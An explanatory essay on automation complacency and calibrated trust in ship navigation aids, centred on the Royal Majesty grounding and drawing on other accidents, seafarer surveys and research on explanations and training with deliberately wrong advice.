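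The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as the ship's owner had configured it to do, and kept sending out positions, now calculated from the ship's compass and speed log. It chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters to show that it had no satellite position. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch probably couldn't hear the chirp. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer hadn't used it.

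The receiver also marked its data as invalid. The autopilot was made by another company, whose engineers had not programmed it to read that mark because they expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blank fields. The autopilot therefore treated the calculated positions as satellite fixes and stopped correcting for wind and current. Wind and sea from the east-north-east pushed the ship off its track at about half a knot on average.

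The officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart each hour, but took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The ship also carried Loran-C, an independent system that used radio transmitters on land. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the GPS error had grown at half a knot, it would have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

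At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not see the buoy because of glare from the setting sun, but he assumed it was the right one. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected.

The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to six. He never found the next buoy, but he told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have missed it. The lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible from them. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action.

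At about 22:20, the ship veered. The captain ran to the bridge, set a second radar to a 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn to starboard, but the ship grounded at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond. It was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB says the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, which is roughly the time since departure, but the GPS signal first failed about 33 and a half hours before the grounding.

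### The cues that misled the crew

The officers had plenty of apparent confirmation that the ship was on track, but most of it came from the same faulty source.

| Reassuring cue | Why it was worthless |
|---|---|
| Hourly plots fell on the planned track | The officers copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver |
| The map on the radar display showed the ship close to its track | The map used the same coordinates |
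| The position alarm stayed silent | It was comparing two calculations based on the same compass and speed log |
| A buoy appeared on radar when expected | A different buoy happened to be in about the right place |
| The officers told the captain they had seen both buoys | One report was a mistake and the other was false |

The position alarm was supposed to sound when the GPS position and the autopilot's dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning too, the alarm was in effect comparing a calculation with itself. The officers probably didn't know this. On earlier voyages, the signal had often dropped out for a few minutes, and the alarm had usually sounded and the map had jumped around, so they had come to expect those signs whenever GPS failed.

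The NTSB compares this with what the researchers Wiener and Curry called "primary/backup inversion" in 1980. People are meant to check a main indicator and use an alarm as backup, but they gradually stop checking and wait for the alarm. On the *Royal Majesty*, the main indicators were the small letters on the receiver. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, but each testified that he had not seen them during the voyage.

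This is *automation complacency*, in which people check a system less because it has been reliable. It isn't simply laziness. The GPS had worked well for more than three years, so each hourly check against Loran-C would nearly always have seemed a waste of time. The checks were still worth making because they took little effort and could catch a rare error with serious consequences. The NTSB concluded that the officers were, "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display".

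The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance first among the probable causes, but it also blamed the equipment's design, the operating procedures and the owner's failure to train its officers. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job. The manufacturer offered classroom and simulator courses, but the owner had not bought them. The manufacturer had also warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in supervising a system that never failed. The officers misused the automation, in Parasuraman and Riley's terms, but the companies that designed, installed and operated it had made misuse likely.

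### Why a good average can mislead

An officer who has learned to question an aid still has to decide when to overrule it. In a hypothetical example, an aid assesses 10,000 contacts (vessels or objects the ship might have to avoid), of which 2% are hard, such as unlit boats or unfamiliar shapes in haze. The aid correctly assesses 99% of routine contacts and 70% of hard ones. The officer alone correctly assesses 95% of both.

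| How the officer uses the aid | Errors on 9,800 routine contacts | Errors on 200 hard contacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Always follows it | 98 | 60 | 158 |
| Follows it only on routine contacts | 98 | 10 | 108 |
| Same, but recognises only half of the hard contacts | 98 | 35 | 133 |
| Recognises every hard contact, but also overrules the aid on 1,250 routine ones | 148 | 10 | 158 |

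The aid is right 98.4% of the time, so always following it is much better than ignoring it. But on the hard contacts it makes six times as many errors as the officer would. The best result depends on the officer recognising those contacts. The last row shows that excessive caution can cancel the whole benefit, because each time the officer overrules the aid on a routine contact, the chance of an error rises from 1% to 5%.

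Officers learn slowly from experience how far to trust the aid. An officer who has dealt with 500 contacts will have met about ten hard ones, and the aid will have been wrong about three of them. The officer will learn nothing from those three errors unless something later reveals them. Owners can speed up this learning by reviewing recordings with the crew and telling them the aid's accuracy separately for fog, darkness and small boats.

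The table also counts all errors equally, although misjudging a floating branch matters less than misjudging a fishing boat. If mistakes about hard contacts are more likely to kill someone, an officer should accept more unnecessary checks to catch them.

### What studies of seafarers and astronauts measured

Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed seafarers and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of one clear traffic situation and one ambiguous one, and described what they would do. They then saw a simulated assistant's decision, with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

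On a five-point scale, participants typically disagreed with statements that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, and were neutral about statements that they could trust it. Their trust was almost the same in both situations. It did not differ significantly by age or experience, but some age groups had only ten people, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Participants typically disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do.

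These results describe attitudes and stated intentions. The assistant was always right, so the survey could not test whether anyone would notice bad advice. Most participants had already chosen a suitable action and had no reason to change it. Everyone saw the explanations before answering the questions about trust, so the survey also could not test whether the explanations affected trust. In their written comments, participants worried about faulty sensors, spoofing and junior officers who never learn to judge traffic for themselves. Those concerns are worth taking seriously, but they are predictions, and the survey did not measure any loss of skill.

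The Norwegian control-room experiment recorded whether people took over the simulated ferry in time. Those who failed did not necessarily trust the ferry too much, because a person who distrusted it but was watching another screen would also have failed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need to record where people looked and what they believed.

The Australian Maritime College and Robosys, a maker of navigation software, took another approach. They asked people to distinguish routes that humans had planned in a simulator from routes planned by the software. In MarineLink's *Time to Rethink Watchkeeping* (2026), a Robosys executive says that the software's choices fell in the middle of the human range and that such exercises build trust. They may well do so, as Lee and See describe research in which people more readily accepted software with a "personality" similar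 to their own. But navigating like a human is weak evidence of safety, since a route can look ordinary and still be based on a false position.

The Apollo landings provide some of the clearest evidence about reliance in spaceflight. On all six, the commander took over from the automatic landing programme before touchdown. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong did so because the programme was taking the craft towards a field of boulders that it could not detect. He chose a new landing place and let the computer continue to help control the craft's attitude and rate of descent. His reliance was specific to each function, as Lee and See recommend. A researcher who only counted takeovers would miss this and could mistake his decision for distrust.

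### Distrust and nuisance alarms

Nuisance alarms are a common cause of disuse. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water beneath the keel. In harbour they set it to zero because it would otherwise have sounded constantly. Nobody set it back after the ship left Bermuda. The NTSB estimates that the normal setting could have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. If the alarm had returned to its normal setting automatically once the ship reached open water, the crew would not have had to remember to change it.

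Parasuraman and Riley trace many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a collision alarm sounds in 95% of dangerous encounters and in 5% of safe ones. In a busy strait where one encounter in 20 is dangerous, half of the alarms are genuine. On an ocean passage where one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one alarm in 54 is genuine. An officer may learn to dismiss the alarm while crossing the ocean, just before entering busy waters where it is most useful. The designer could use a stricter alarm threshold in open water, where the ship usually has more room to respond, and tell the officer when the threshold changes.

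According to MarineLink, the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) observed in its 2025 annual report that people make poor monitors and find other things to do when they are under-stimulated, and that they can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of trouble. An officer may avoid such a function because it is hard to set up or because they dislike being interrupted, rather than because they distrust the equipment.

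Officers can also rely too much on one function and too little on another at the same time. In September 2013, the tanker *Ovit* ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait while following a planned route that passed over it. The MAIB found that the officer on watch had relied on the route shown on the electronic chart, while the chart system's audible alarm was not working. The officer took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground. Raising or lowering trust in electronic charts in general would have addressed only half of this problem.

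Ignoring good advice can be just as dangerous. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision avoidance systems instructed the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The passenger jet's crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the collision killed 71 people. The crew had little time to choose between the two instructions, and the rules did not state clearly enough which took priority. The owner of a ship with both an AI aid and a shore centre should decide in advance which one the crew should follow if their instructions conflict.

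### Showing the mode and the uncertainty

The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver displayed calculated coordinates in the same size and format as satellite fixes, and the warning letters were smaller than ordinary status information. A better display would make calculated positions look different from satellite fixes and show the source of the position on the main console. It could also draw a circle around the ship to show the possible error. If designers allow for an unmeasured drift of one knot, the circle will have a radius of 24 nautical miles after a day without a fix, so few officers would mistake the position for one accurate to 100 metres.

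The circle is reliable only if the software can detect problems with its inputs. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot did not detect that it was receiving calculated positions, so it would have drawn a small circle. Successful spoofing would also produce a small circle. For this reason, the NTSB's recommendation that bridge systems compare independent position receivers and alert the crew to a large discrepancy was more important than any change to the lettering.

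The NTSB also recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them. Such an alarm would almost certainly have alerted the crew soon after they left Bermuda. But the ship's reception often dropped out briefly, and a crew that has to silence an alarm several times a day may start doing it without thinking. One compromise is to show a message at once and start the persistent alarm only if the signal has not returned after five minutes. At half a knot, the ship would drift less than 80 metres in that time, which hardly matters in mid-ocean, but in a narrow channel the alarm should sound immediately.

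*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025, proposes a more ambitious display that would estimate the operator's mental state, possibly from brain activity, and adjust what it explains and when. This could spare a busy operator irrelevant detail. But hiding information when the software estimates that the operator is overloaded adds another mode change that the operator might not notice. Designers should at least keep the source of the position and any loss of sensors visible at all times.

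### When explanations help

Explanations can make people trust advice without making them better at judging it. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI system's help with tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The experiments did not involve navigation, but a ship's officer has the same difficulty, because a fluent explanation can sound as convincing for a wrong answer as for a correct one.

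An explanation is more useful if it gives the officer something to check. The scores in the Antwerp survey showed participants how much speed and rudder had influenced the assistant's decision, which doesn't help an officer find out whether the assistant has missed a boat. An officer can look through the window to check an explanation such as "turning to starboard because the red-hulled ship is crossing from the right at two miles". An explanation should also mention important evidence that is missing, such as the view from a blinded camera.

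On the *Royal Majesty*, the statement "the ship is on track because its position is within 200 metres of the planned line" would have accurately described the software's reasoning and reassured the officers. A message such as "Position calculated from compass and speed; last satellite fix at 13:09 yesterday" would have exposed the problem.

Another method is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the software's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar techniques in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations alone did. Participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an owner who chooses the display officers like best may get a less effective one. The method takes time, so it suits route planning and quiet watches better than encounters in which an officer has seconds to respond.

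### Practising with wrong advice

Lessons that cover only normal operation teach officers how to use the system and give them more reasons to trust it. Officers also need to see it fail, including in ways that produce no alarm. In a useful exercise for a crew like the *Royal Majesty*'s, the instructor would disconnect the simulated antenna, leave the map looking normal, and wait for someone to compare it with another source. The instructor should then explain why the alarm did not sound, so that the officers can recognise other faults of the same kind.

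Apollo 11 shows that practising failures can also prevent unnecessary distrust. In a rehearsal shortly before the mission, flight controllers abandoned a simulated Moon landing because of a computer alarm. The instructors told them afterwards that the landing could have continued, and the team listed the alarms that required an abort. Similar alarms sounded several times during the real descent, and the controllers quickly told the crew to carry on. Without the rehearsal, they might well have called off a landing that the computer could still support.

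Tsipursky, in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, proposes a drill in which an AI aid gives a reassuring summary and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation from another source. The trainee has to identify the summary's claims, the evidence that would confirm or contradict them, what remains unknown, and when to call the officer in charge. The exercise is sensible and easy enough to run aboard, but the article is an opinion piece that reports no trial of the drill, so it doesn't show that the drill improves performance at sea.

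If the aid is wrong in every drill, officers will learn to overrule it every time. The instructor should therefore include cases in which the aid is right and the conflicting observation is wrong, such as when a lookout mistakes a distant ship's lights for a nearby boat's. If the aid is right in 12 of 20 exercises, an officer who always follows it will succeed in those 12 and fail the other eight, while one who always overrules it will do the opposite. Scoring the two kinds of exercise separately reveals both habits, which would be harder to see in an overall mark.

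Trainers should also vary the rate and kind of errors. In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people who supervised automation while doing other tasks detected fewer failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A simulator can provide this variation safely, without making a real ship's equipment unreliable. Trainees must still know how often the real system fails, or they may expect the simulator's high failure rate on the bridge.

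### Keeping the officer's own judgement in practice

Knowing when to overrule an aid is useful only if the officer can do better alone. In the example with 10,000 contacts, the officer is right about 95% of the hard ones. If lack of practice lowers that to 70%, the officer will make 60 errors on hard contacts, the same number as the aid, and even knowing exactly which contacts are hard will bring no benefit.

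Research on pilots suggests which skills to practise. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If the same applies at sea, an hour of manual steering will help less than the same time spent fixing the ship's position by radar and visual bearings and predicting where nearby vessels will go.

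An owner can let officers practise without the aid's advice while keeping its protection. On some quiet watches, the aid could hide its advice unless a collision risk became urgent, then show at the end where its assessments had differed from the officer's. Junior officers should do this most often, since they may otherwise never develop the judgement that their seniors fear losing. The comparison would also show each officer where the aid does better than they do, which matters as much for calibrated trust as knowing where it does worse.
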